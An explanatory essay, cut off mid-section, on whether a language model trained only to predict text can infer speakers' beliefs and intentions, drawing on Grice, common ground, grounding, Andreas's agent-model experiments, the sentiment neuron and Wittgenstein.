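# Can a predictor trained only on text infer what speakers think and mean?

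## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting text. The people who wrote that text had beliefs and desires, and were mostly trying to communicate something. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program can learn about those beliefs and aims from the writing alone.

Suppose a man says he is in a hurry and asks, "is there any way we can settle this right now?" Someone could easily translate the question without knowing what he wants. He might be a customer waiting for a bill, or he might be tired of quarrelling with his brother. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), he is a driver stopped by police for speeding, and he is hinting at a bribe.

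A program given this message might predict how the exchange continues, for instance that a request for the driver's licence is more likely than an unrelated reply. It might also infer the state of mind that led the driver to ask, such as a wish to get away, a belief that the officer might take a bribe, and a fear of offering one outright. Finally, it might understand the driver. Most people would say that understanding him takes more than guessing his motives correctly, though they disagree about what else it takes. It may require having wanted something badly oneself, or being able to ask him what he meant and answer for one's own reply.

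It is possible to predict a speaker's words without inferring what the speaker thinks, and the reverse is also possible. A clerk who has filed ten thousand transcripts of traffic stops could predict the officer's next line from the usual order of phrases and have no opinion about the driver. A detective could know exactly what the driver wants without being able to predict the driver's next words. The term *speaker's state* covers the beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings that a person has when writing or speaking. *Theory of mind* is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute such states to others and to predict from them what people do.

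### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. Its task is to estimate a conditional probability:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The bar means "given". After "The capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" should be high and that of "soup" very low. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training brings this about. The program turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token the writer actually put next, then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. Developers repeat this step over hundreds of billions of words.

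The usual score for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to the actual token, so lower scores are better. A probability of one half scores one bit, a quarter scores two bits, and a confident mistake scores many bits. Since the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a program with a low average score has a good estimate of how likely people are to write any given text.

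This is a more modest goal than learning a language in full. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, recall E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that a learner who sees an endless stream of grammatical sentences, but is never told which strings are ungrammatical, has in general no guarantee of arriving at the right grammar. Learning becomes feasible when the goal is a probability distribution over strings instead of a strict line between grammatical and ungrammatical ones. But the training score rewards only that distribution. It doesn't include the writer's beliefs and aims, which can affect training only insofar as they help predict the next token.

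### Inferring what the text does not show

Inferring what a writer thinks may well help a predictor of text. A writer's belief is a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that helps produce what we observe, in this case the writer's sentences. Bayes' rule is the standard way to infer a latent variable from an observation.

Suppose that 10% of the writers in some collection are physicists. A certain sentence has a probability of 0.9 if the writer is a physicist and of 0.2 if the writer is anyone else. Having seen the sentence, how likely is it that a physicist wrote it? Among 1,000 writers there are 100 physicists, of whom 90 would write the sentence, and 900 other people, of whom 180 would. So 90 of the 270 people who write it are physicists. In symbols:

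P(physicist | sentence) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

The 10% is the *prior*, the probability before considering the evidence, and the one third is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. Although the sentence is much more typical of physicists, the writer is probably not a physicist, because there are so few of them.

The posterior probability that the writer is a physicist helps predict what comes next. Suppose that physicists follow this sentence with an equation 70% of the time and other people do so 10% of the time. The probability that an equation comes next is then (1/3 × 0.7) + (2/3 × 0.1) = 0.3. A program could reach this number by working out how likely the writer is to be a physicist. It could also reach it by counting how often an equation follows such sentences, with nothing inside it that corresponds to physicists. The two programs make the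 same prediction for this sentence, but they can differ on unusual combinations of sentences, which have few or no earlier examples to count.

Bayes' rule does not create information either. If physicists and everybody else wrote the sentence equally often, the posterior would stay at 10%, and if the two groups wrote in exactly the same way, no amount of text would be enough to tell them apart. A hidden state is *identifiable* if no other state would produce the same distribution of observations. The stopped driver example raises another difficulty, because the prior depends on what the observer knows about the situation. Someone who can see the roadside and the patrol car would consider a bribe plausible, while someone who has only the words would consider it very unlikely.

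### What a speaker means

What a speaker means by an utterance is the part of the speaker's state that has a special standing in the theory of language. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes this from another use of the word "mean". If spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken, because somebody meant that by them. Grice asks what it is to mean something in this second sense.

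Grice argues that meaning something takes more than intending somebody to believe it. The speaker must at least also intend the audience to recognise that intention. In his example, a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. The man intends to influence what the detective believes, but he has not told the detective anything.

Even that is too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but the head would have convinced her however it had reached her. Grice draws the same contrast using a photograph and a drawing of a man's wife with another man. The husband will draw his own conclusion from the photograph even if he finds it by accident, but the drawing informs him only if he thinks the person who drew it meant to inform him and wasn't just doodling. So the audience's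 recognition of the speaker's intention must help produce the effect. In Grice's rough formula, the speaker intends the utterance to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of his intention". A *communicative intention* is therefore what a speaker wants an audience to grasp or do by recognising that the speaker wants it.

The communicative intention is much narrower than the speaker's state of mind. Grice holds that if a speaker gives someone information in the hope that he will act on it, the hoped-for action is not part of what the speaker meant. If the driver is rushing to catch a flight, the flight explains his behaviour, but he did not mean anything about it. A reader could get the communicative intention right and miss most of what was on the speaker's mind.

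Grice thinks we recognize speakers' intentions by ordinary criteria, without filling our conversations with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". We presume that a speaker intends what people normally convey with the words, and we want a good reason before concluding otherwise. In cases of doubt we look at the situation. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, does not want a bicycle pump. These criteria are public, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn intentions from a record, though some of the evidence, like the fire, may be missing from it.

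The *conventional meaning* of an expression is what it means in a language across all occasions of its use. Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to his workmates. The conventional meaning is a slab, but the builder means that they should bring him one. Grice was inclined to think that conventional meaning ultimately depends on what people intend by their words on particular occasions, though he acknowledged that this was controversial, and it still is. A program with no intentions produces no meaningful sentences if meaning depends on the present speaker's intentions, but it may produce them if a community's conventions are enough.

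### Common ground and two kinds of grounding

The builder can use just one word because his workmates already know what they are all doing. *Common ground* is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and take each other to take for granted. The second condition can fail even when everyone has the same information. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message separately to Barney. Both men now have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she had sent one email to both of them, her visit would have been common ground between them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly treats common ground as a property of sets of individuals, not of any one individual.

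Theorists disagree about how many levels mutual awareness must have. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish require three: both parties believe something, both believe that they both believe it, and both believe that they both have that second belief. Others hold that the levels continue without end, which would seem to require anyone with common ground to have infinitely many beliefs.

Common ground is also narrower than *context*, which is everything other than the current utterance that helps determine what the speaker means, including earlier text and the situation outside the text. A marble in a speaker's pocket is part of the situation, but it is not common ground until he reveals it. Cheng and Cotterell assume for simplicity that speaker and listener share the whole context, and they acknowledge that this is often false in practice.

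The driver's hint is a hard case for these definitions. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose work established the notion of common ground, allows that two people can mutually believe something that is not common ground because one of them is not prepared to acknowledge it. On this view, the driver and the officer both know that a bribe is on offer, and each knows that the other knows, but the offer is not common ground. The encyclopedia entry objects that this contradicts Stalnaker's own definition, under which mutual belief is enough. Either way, the driver has chosen his words so that a transcript would look innocent. He has deliberately left out what a reader of the transcript most needs to know, although the officer's reply may reveal it.

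The word "grounding" causes more confusion than any other in this debate. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it, two of which matter most for what follows.

*Symbol grounding* is the connection of words to the things and experiences they are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unknown string leads to more unknown strings, so the learner can never find out what any of them means. Scholars have deciphered dead languages in conditions not much better, but Harnad points out that they already had a first language and experience of the world. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same difficulty arises for programs that compute with vectors, although they think some current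 models can overcome it.

*Conversational grounding* is how people in a conversation check and establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give an example from a collection of recorded English conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan conclude that uttering the question was not enough for Alan to have asked it. A contribution to a conversation needs a presentation, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Both people aim to reach a mutual belief that the utterance has been understood well enough for their current purposes.

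Neither kind of grounding guarantees the other. A program with a camera could connect the word "car" to cars without ever checking whether anyone understood its output, and two people who have never seen the sea can make sure they understand each other when they talk about a shipwreck. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP (2021)* finds that language technologists mostly use the word for linking text to a knowledge base, images or surrounding discourse, whereas cognitive scientists mean the building of common ground. A claim that a model is "grounded" can therefore be true in one field's sense and false in the other's. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that the two kinds are still connected, because speakers may attach the same word to the world in different ways and have to work this out through conversation.

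### What "text alone" covers

A *text-only predictor* is a system trained only to predict the next piece of written text. Its training text includes novels, letters, transcripts of conversations, and many passages in which people explain what they felt or meant. The training includes no sight of the things discussed, no tone of voice, and no replies to the system itself.

*Pretraining*, the first stage in building a language model, fits the definition when the data are all text. A model that has had only this stage does not behave like a chatbot. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument, gives the example of GPT-2, an old and weak model that has only been pretrained. Asked who was president in 1880, GPT-2 continues the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" instead of answering, because a fragment like that usually leads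 to more prose in ordinary writing.

Developers turn such a model into an assistant by *post-training*, which is later training that uses human judgements, rewards or interaction. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. The column concludes that it is false to call today's assistants next-word predictors. A reader replied beneath it that they still produce their output by predicting tokens, and that post-training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the mechanism, but an assistant's probabilities no longer come only from what people wrote. Cheng and Cotterell note that human preferences carry a signal about successful communication that raw text does not contain.

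The laboratories' documents support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a variant with "reduced safety training", which implies that the ordinary version received more of it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "Alignment Values Training". Neither phrase describes the training in much detail. Nvidia has disclosed more about a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. According to The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model*, the model accepts text, images, video and audio, and its training included reinforcement learning in 25 environments, with tasks such as clicking on the right part of a screen.

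So results about text-only predictors do not automatically apply to current systems. Even if text provably cannot teach something, images or human ratings might. A chatbot's success in guessing what people want is also weak evidence that it gained the ability from text prediction. "Text alone" can describe what a system receives when it interprets a message, as well as its training data. A model trained on any amount of video still cannot see the patrol car if it receives only the driver's one line.

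There are three competing views of the text-only predictor. The inferential view holds that what people write depends on what they believe and want, so a program that predicts their writing well enough must infer those states. Jacob Andreas's account of language models as models of the writers behind the text is an example. The cooperative view holds that language is a joint activity resting on shared experience, which text does not contain. On this view, a text-only predictor is like Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus, which taps a telegraph cable and learns the patterns of the messages without any access to what they are about. The conventional view holds that words have meaning whatever their user intends or has lived through, so a program's sentences can be meaningful even if it infers nothing about anybody. This view can be combined with either of the others, since it concerns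 the words and not the people. The disagreements depend on whether a body of text fits only one set of beliefs and intentions, how much of what people mean is never written down, and whether descriptions of colour or pain can stand in for having seen or felt them. They also depend on whether trained models do anything like the calculation about the physicists, and whether an *overhearer*, who receives every word of a conversation but takes no part in it, can understand the people talking.

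## The case that predicting text requires inferring the speaker

On the inferential view, the text so far is evidence about the writer's state, because that state helped to cause it. So the best possible prediction considers every state the writer might be in, works out how likely a writer in that state would be to use each word next, and averages the results, with more weight on the more probable states:

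P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | state, text) × P(state | text)

The Σ means that we add the products over all possible states. Statisticians call such a sum a mixture. The earlier calculation about the physicists was a mixture with two states.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a story set among friends in a bar. A program that uses only the last few words may miss the setting and continue with "three course menu", while one that treats the document as coming from a hidden context, "friends in a bar", will put more probability on "beer" and "wine". The hidden context in this example is a scene rather than a state of mind, but the mathematics is the same.

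A program that ignores the writer's state of mind predicts less accurately wherever that state affects the text. It can't make up for this by memorising which words usually follow which. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so almost every long passage is new. The program needs a compact summary of the text so far that also works for passages it has never seen. The writer's state of mind is a good candidate, since one fact about a writer, such as that she distrusts doctors, affects thousands of things she might write. On the inferential view, this is why a predictor that keeps improving will come to represent what writers think.

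Some of these steps are more secure than others. The formula is a theorem of probability and holds for any hidden fact about the writer, including her shoe size. But shoe size hardly affects what anyone writes, so a predictor loses almost nothing by ignoring it. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for a summary of the past to be good enough, which is that it determines the probabilities of the next token. Anything else in the past is irrelevant to the training score. In a language where each token depended only on the one before it, a perfect predictor would need to remember only one token, whatever the writers had been thinking. Training therefore pushes a program to track only those parts of a writer's state that affect the words, and two different states may affect them in the same way. People most dispute the last step, from what would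 help prediction to what a program actually learns.

### Advocates and an objection

Ilya Sutskever made the boldest form of the argument in 2023, when he was chief scientist of OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a program trained to predict what people write could ever do more than match them. Sutskever answered that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that this is statistics, but asked what in the world creates the statistics. For text, people do, and he said their thoughts, feelings and ideas "could be deduced from next-token prediction". He concluded that a good enough program could learn from ordinary people how someone wiser than any of them would behave. The argument depends largely on how good the predictions must be before thoughts become deducible, which he did not say.

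In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) credits Sutskever with the idea that text is a shadow, and that learning to predict it means learning to predict whatever casts the shadow. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a writer is harder than being the writer. Someone asked to make up random words can easily say "mongo", but a predictor would have to know an extraordinary amount about that person to give "mongo" even a 20% chance beforehand. Similarly, people make mistakes without effort, but an observer needs detailed knowledge of a person to foresee which mistake they will make. Yudkowsky says that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, is trained on a task that requires modeling what the writer was thinking. He doesn't claim that it succeeds or expect it to think as people do. He compares an ideal predictor to an actress who can portray someone's errors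 without being prone to them.

Jan Kulveit, another researcher on AI safety, objected in the comments that one can infer very little about what a system will do from what its training score rewards in principle. Many people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but the difficulty of that task doesn't tell us much about them. A system with limited resources uses them where they improve its predictions most. Kulveit thinks that such a system would often predict a writer's systematic mistakes by imitating the process behind them, and would not try to predict the random ones. Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. The game is very hard in one sense, because perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program can win a third of the time by guessing.

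In the longer thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied that he was targeting the argument that AI systems trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. A later review of the piece makes the same defence at more length. The reviewer concedes that the lowest possible training score does not show what any given system will attain. But the argument requires only that the score keeps rewarding improvement after a system reaches human level, and it does. Kulveit had accepted that conclusion from the start and objected only to the reasoning.

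The reply answers the question of whether ability has a ceiling, but it gives the inferential view little support. Whether a model has learned to infer writers' beliefs depends on what training achieved, and a model may make very few such inferences even if its score rewards them without limit. Christiano adds that a model may reason well because it has worked out how people think, or because it copies steps of reasoning that people have written down. Copying the steps need not involve any inference about the person who took them.

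Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the training task, saying that a language model can't really think or understand because it is just a next-token predictor. Scott Alexander answered them in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), written after he read the comments on Kelsey Piper's column in The Argument. He thinks they confuse the goal that shaped a system with the processes inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander adds that brains seem to learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the result is that the child can add.

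Alexander's evidence from language models is a study by a team at Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The team found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. So training on prediction can produce mechanisms very different from a table of word frequencies. Alexander infers that the inside of a model probably amounts to a model of the world, but an example about counting characters is limited evidence for that. His main point, which is close to Kulveit's, is that the training goal doesn't determine how a system works inside. If they are right, we can't conclude from a program's training on token prediction that it lacks a model of the speaker, or from the difficulty of the task that it has one.

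### Language models as models of writers

Jacob Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turns the question into one that experiments can address. He starts from the belief-desire-intention model, an account of action that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. These lead to intentions, some of them communicative, and communicative intentions lead to utterances. In the stopped driver's case, the intention is to hint at a bribe and the utterance is his question. Andreas writes the process as three random draws, where ~ means "drawn from":

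(beliefs, desires) ~ P(beliefs, desires)

intention ~ P(intention | beliefs, desires)

utterance ~ P(utterance | intention)

The first draw selects a writer from the population, the second selects something for the writer to communicate, and the third selects the words. Only the words reach the training data. A language model estimates the overall distribution of utterances, which is the same mixture as before but with the writer's state divided into parts. Andreas imagines a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that". Very few people believe this, so there are hardly any examples to count, and continuing the text plausibly depends on guessing what else such a person would believe.

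Andreas makes two claims. The first (C1) is that when current models predict text, they sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the person who produced it, or of people mentioned in it. The second (C2) is that these representations affect the model's output as a person's state affects what the person says. C2 matters because a model could represent the writer's beliefs without using that representation. Neither claim implies that the model has beliefs of its own, since the beliefs it represents are those of whichever writer it is modelling at the time. The model has learned from people who contradict each other, and Andreas sees no reason to expect it as a whole to hold a view on anything.

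Andreas first tested the claims in an artificial world where an encyclopedia has three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author, who lists propositions that he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them. The network was an older kind that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, here a list of 512 numbers. The articles carried no labels showing the author's type.

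The network learned to write individually coherent articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the equal thirds in the training data. Andreas then fitted a simple classifier to the network's running summary at the fifth token of each article. It identified the author's type in 98% of articles it had not been fitted on, which supports C1. To test C2, he started the network from the average summary for A-type articles. The network then wrote A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

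A short calculation shows why training favours keeping track of the author. Suppose the two sets of propositions are the same size and don't overlap, and an article opens with a proposition from A's set, so the author can't be B-type. An A-type author always chooses from that set and an O-type author does so half the time, so the odds are two to one that the author is A-type. The probability that the next proposition comes from B's set is then 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. After five propositions in a row from A's set, the odds have risen to 32 to one and the probability has dropped to 1/66. A program that looked only at the latest proposition would still put the probability at 1/6, and would score worse as a result.

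On the same assumptions, no observer could identify the author's type after five propositions more than about 98% of the time, because one O-type author in sixteen will by chance have drawn all five from a single set. If each of the network's tokens was one proposition, its summary therefore held nearly all the available information. But a running tally of the propositions from each set would hold just as much. Inferring the author's beliefs and counting the author's statements give the same answer in this world, so the experiment can't show which the network was doing. Real writers' statements are harder to tally because, as Andreas says, real writers write to achieve particular goals and their beliefs are too complicated to list.

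### The sentiment neuron and other early results

Product reviews are real text with a similar structure, since customers disagree with each other about a product but each review is mostly consistent. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, roughly the next letter, and never gave it the star ratings. They found that a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable or unfavourable. A threshold on that unit's value classified film reviews from the website IMDB with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%, so that one unit carried nearly all of the network's information about sentiment.

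The unit also influenced what the network wrote. Fixing its value at the positive end produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", while fixing it at the negative end produced complaints, though sometimes with a favourable sentence among them. Andreas takes this as evidence for both of his claims, because the wish to express a positive or negative attitude is part of a reviewer's communicative intention.

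It is a modest part, though. A conventional classifier that counted runs of up to three words, and learned from labelled reviews, scored 91.87% on the same test, so the accuracy doesn't indicate any deep insight into reviewers. The feature is remarkable because it appeared without labels, in a network trained only to predict the next byte. The unit also measures the attitude that a review expresses, which may not be the reviewer's own. If a seller wrote fake praise for his own product, the review would presumably get a high value. The network was also trained only on product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, where hospitality and atmosphere matter, Radford and colleagues found that its accuracy hardly improved however many labelled examples they supplied.

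Andreas also draws on two studies of somewhat larger models. In the first, Belinda Li and colleagues examined models reading text adventures and descriptions of laboratory procedures. A simple readout recovered the current state of the objects with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. After the researchers changed the model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats this as a representation of belief, because the texts describe what somebody has observed. But the person's belief about the beaker presumably matched its contents throughout, and only a case where they differ could show which one the model represents.

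The second study concerned desires. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. About 38% of the answers were true after an ordinary introduction, 58% after one that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to be truthful, and less than 20% after some conspiracy theories. A model that inferred the supposed author's goals would behave this way, but so would one that had only learned that careful-sounding text tends to be accurate. The researchers did not look inside the models in this comparison to see which explanation was right.

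These are all early results from models that are small by present standards, and Andreas claims only that they reveal "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions. His paper opens with an example in which GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, wrote something that no author with consistent beliefs would write. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died," it continued that grilled cheese was her favourite food and that she always made it for the writer as a child. Andreas suggests several causes, including that programs often learn the wrong hidden variable when they are shown no examples of the right one, and that a person's full state would not fit into the few thousand tokens that models could then take in at once. He thinks even a small number of documents labelled with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

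### How people infer what a speaker means

Research on people also supports the inferential view. If human listeners understand language by working backwards from words to the speaker's mental states, a program that did the same would be doing something recognisably like comprehension. Andreas, in *Working notes on language and the representation of meaning*, holds that nobody can understand language without a model of what the speaker believes and values. He retells a story about the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who shook her host's hand as she left a dinner party and swore at him in a sentence built exactly like a thank-you. The host told her she was very welcome. She could count on that answer because she knew how he would interpret her. In Andreas's terms, a level-zero speaker mechanically puts beliefs into words and a level-zero hearer mechanically takes them in, while a level-one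 speaker chooses words according to the beliefs they will produce in the hearer.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, now known as the rational speech act model. Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use only one word to pick out one of them. The listener hears "blue" and has to work out which object the speaker means.

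Taken literally, "blue" fits two objects equally well. But the listener can ask what the speaker would have said in each case. The model assumes that speakers prefer specific words. Each word that is true of the object gets a weight of one divided by the number of objects it fits, and the speaker chooses words in proportion to their weights. For the blue circle, "circle" has a weight of 1 and "blue" a weight of 1/2, so the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time. The full set of probabilities is:

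| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The listener then applies Bayes' rule. If the speaker was equally likely to mean any of the three objects, the priors cancel:

P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3 + 0) = 3/5

So the listener gives the blue square a 60% probability and the blue circle 40%. The circle is less likely because a speaker who meant it could have said "circle", which would have identified it unambiguously.

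Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking three groups of people on the internet to place bets. The first group bet on which word a speaker would use. The second bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured the priors, and the third did the same for a known word such as "blue". When combined with the measured priors, the model of the speaker gave predictions that correlated with the third group's bets at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because "blue" obviously does not refer to a green square. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was still 0.87.

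The model can be so simple because Frank and Goodman supply much of the information it needs. They give the speaker and listener the same objects, the same vocabulary, and a meaning for every word that determines which objects it fits. They also assume that the speaker is trying to be informative. They could not calculate which objects people would find most noticeable, so they asked people who could see them. A text-only predictor is given none of this, so it would have to work out the objects, the meanings and the speaker's aims from text, and then reason from them as the listener does.

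Listeners in that game infer only which object the speaker has in mind. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021), in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, showed that people can also infer what a speaker knows, even from a phrase that doesn't mention mental states. If a friend asks for "the cup" when there are two cups of different colours in the kitchen, the friend probably hasn't noticed one of them. Suppose people who know about both cups leave out the colour 5% of the time, while people who know about only one leave it out half the time. If the two cases were equally likely before the friend spoke, the chance that the friend knows about both cups falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or one in eleven.

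In their first experiment, participants saw two displays of four shapes each, with a phrase from the speaker describing one shape in each display. The speaker had a blind spot at one of the four positions. Participants had to work out which shapes the speaker meant and where the blind spot was. The researchers compared participants' answers with a model that applied Bayes' rule to both questions at once and allowed for speakers who add colour words they don't need. Its estimates of the blind spot correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.95. The correlation was 0.56 for a simpler model, which assumed only that speakers describe things they can see and ignored their choice of adjectives. Both models identified the shapes equally well. Individual answers were noisier, with an average correlation of 0.59 for the Bayesian model and 0.35 for the simpler one.

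In a second experiment, participants adjusted their inferences to a particular speaker's habits after a few examples. A predictor trained on a large body of text might learn such habits too. But the participants could always see all four shapes, including the one hidden from the speaker. A reader who had only the words "the triangle" could not know that there was a second triangle, so would have no reason to suspect that the speaker had missed one.

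## The case that meaning depends on cooperation and shared experience

The participants in Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez's experiments could see the shapes and could assume that the speaker was trying to help them find one. Supporters of the cooperative view think that circumstances like these give words their meaning in the first place. Someone who has only the words afterwards lacks most of those circumstances.

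### Words as part of an activity

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, begins with Augustine's account of how he learned to talk. Augustine's elders named things and moved towards them, and he gathered which sound stood for which thing. Wittgenstein replies that this describes only a small part of language, and he invents a simple language that Augustine's account does fit. A builder and his assistant have a whole language of four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls one out, and the assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein calls the words, together with the actions around them, a *language-game*.

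The call might bring a picture of a slab to the assistant's mind, but Wittgenstein thinks this is not what the word is for. With different training, the same word and picture could have led the assistant to do something else. He compares the word to a rod that works a brake. The rod is a brake lever only while connected to the rest of the mechanism, and on its own it could be anything.

In another of the games, the assistant reports how many stones are in a pile. He might say "Five slabs" in exactly the tone that the builder uses to order five slabs, but he is giving a report and the builder is giving an order. A transcript would often make the difference clear, because the builder asks a question before he gets a report. The example shows that we cannot tell from a phrase alone how it is being used, but it leaves open how much we could tell from a long record of phrases.

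Showing the learner things is not enough either. If someone points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'", the learner may think "two" is the name of that group of nuts. Wittgenstein argues that pointing helps only a person who already understands what role the new word will play, just as "This is the king" helps only a person who knows what a piece in a game is. A program given photographs along with its text would face the same difficulty, although many examples of pairs might narrow the possibilities.

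Wittgenstein also writes that to imagine a language is to imagine a "form of life", and some readers think the phrase is central to understanding the whole book. The philosopher Peter Hacker points out that it occurs rarely and that, in one sense, the book does not depend on it. He gives more weight to related ideas, such as language-games, practice and following rules.

Wittgenstein's view is popularly summarized as "meaning is use". The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that "use" here refers to what people do with words in the world to communicate with other people, not to which words tend to occur near each other in a collection of texts. On this reading, the summary doesn't imply that a program can learn meaning by processing billions of examples of people using words.

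### What cooperation lets a listener work out

A listener still has to get from the words to what this speaker wants on this occasion. Grice (1975) explained how in *Logic and Conversation*. According to his *cooperative principle*, people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Under his more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a speaker seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a thought that would make the remark cooperative. Grice calls a thought conveyed this way a *conversational implicature*.

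In one of his examples, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who is applying for a job in philosophy. The whole letter consists of two remarks, that Mr X's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can reason as follows:

1. The tutor has said much less than a reference needs to say.
2. He is not refusing to cooperate, because in that case he had no reason to write at all.
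3. He is not short of information, because Mr X is his pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more.
4. So he must want to convey something that he is reluctant to write down.
5. That makes sense only if he thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy.
6. He knows that the reader can work this out, and he has done nothing to prevent it. So this is what he means.

The conventional meaning of the letter's sentences does not include the tutor's opinion of Mr X. To infer it, according to Grice, a reader relies on the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, some background knowledge, and the fact that both sides have all of this and know or assume that they do. A text-only predictor could plausibly learn how reference letters work, since people have written a great deal about them, but it may not know what this tutor and this reader take for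 granted. For example, an outsider reading the letter would not know whether Mr X had applied to teach philosophy or English, and for an English job the first remark might be real praise.

Grice allows listeners to grasp an implicature intuitively, without going through the steps, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. Most people who read references presumably recognise faint praise by habit. If a program had learned the same habit from examples, that alone would not mean it had missed what the tutor meant.

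The cooperation Grice has in mind is also fairly limited. He compares a conversation to two people mending a car, each of whom may plan to drive off and leave the other stranded. The stopped driver and the police officer have opposed interests, but the driver can hint at a bribe only because he expects the officer to look for how his question is relevant. Grice wanted to show that anyone who cares about the aims of conversation has reason to follow the cooperative principle, but he admitted he was not certain this could be shown.

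### Convention and joint action

In Grice's account, the reader starts from the conventional meaning of the words. David Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, asked why such meanings persist when nobody explicitly agreed on them. He treated them as solutions to coordination problems, in which people want their choices to fit together and more than one combination would work. In one of his examples, a telephone call is cut off. The two people can reconnect only if one calls back while the other waits, because neither gets through if both call. It hardly matters which of them calls.

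Words pose a problem of the same kind. Suppose the builder needs only slabs and blocks. He must choose which word to call for which stone, and the assistant must choose which stone to bring for which word. The table gives the benefit to the builder and then to the assistant:

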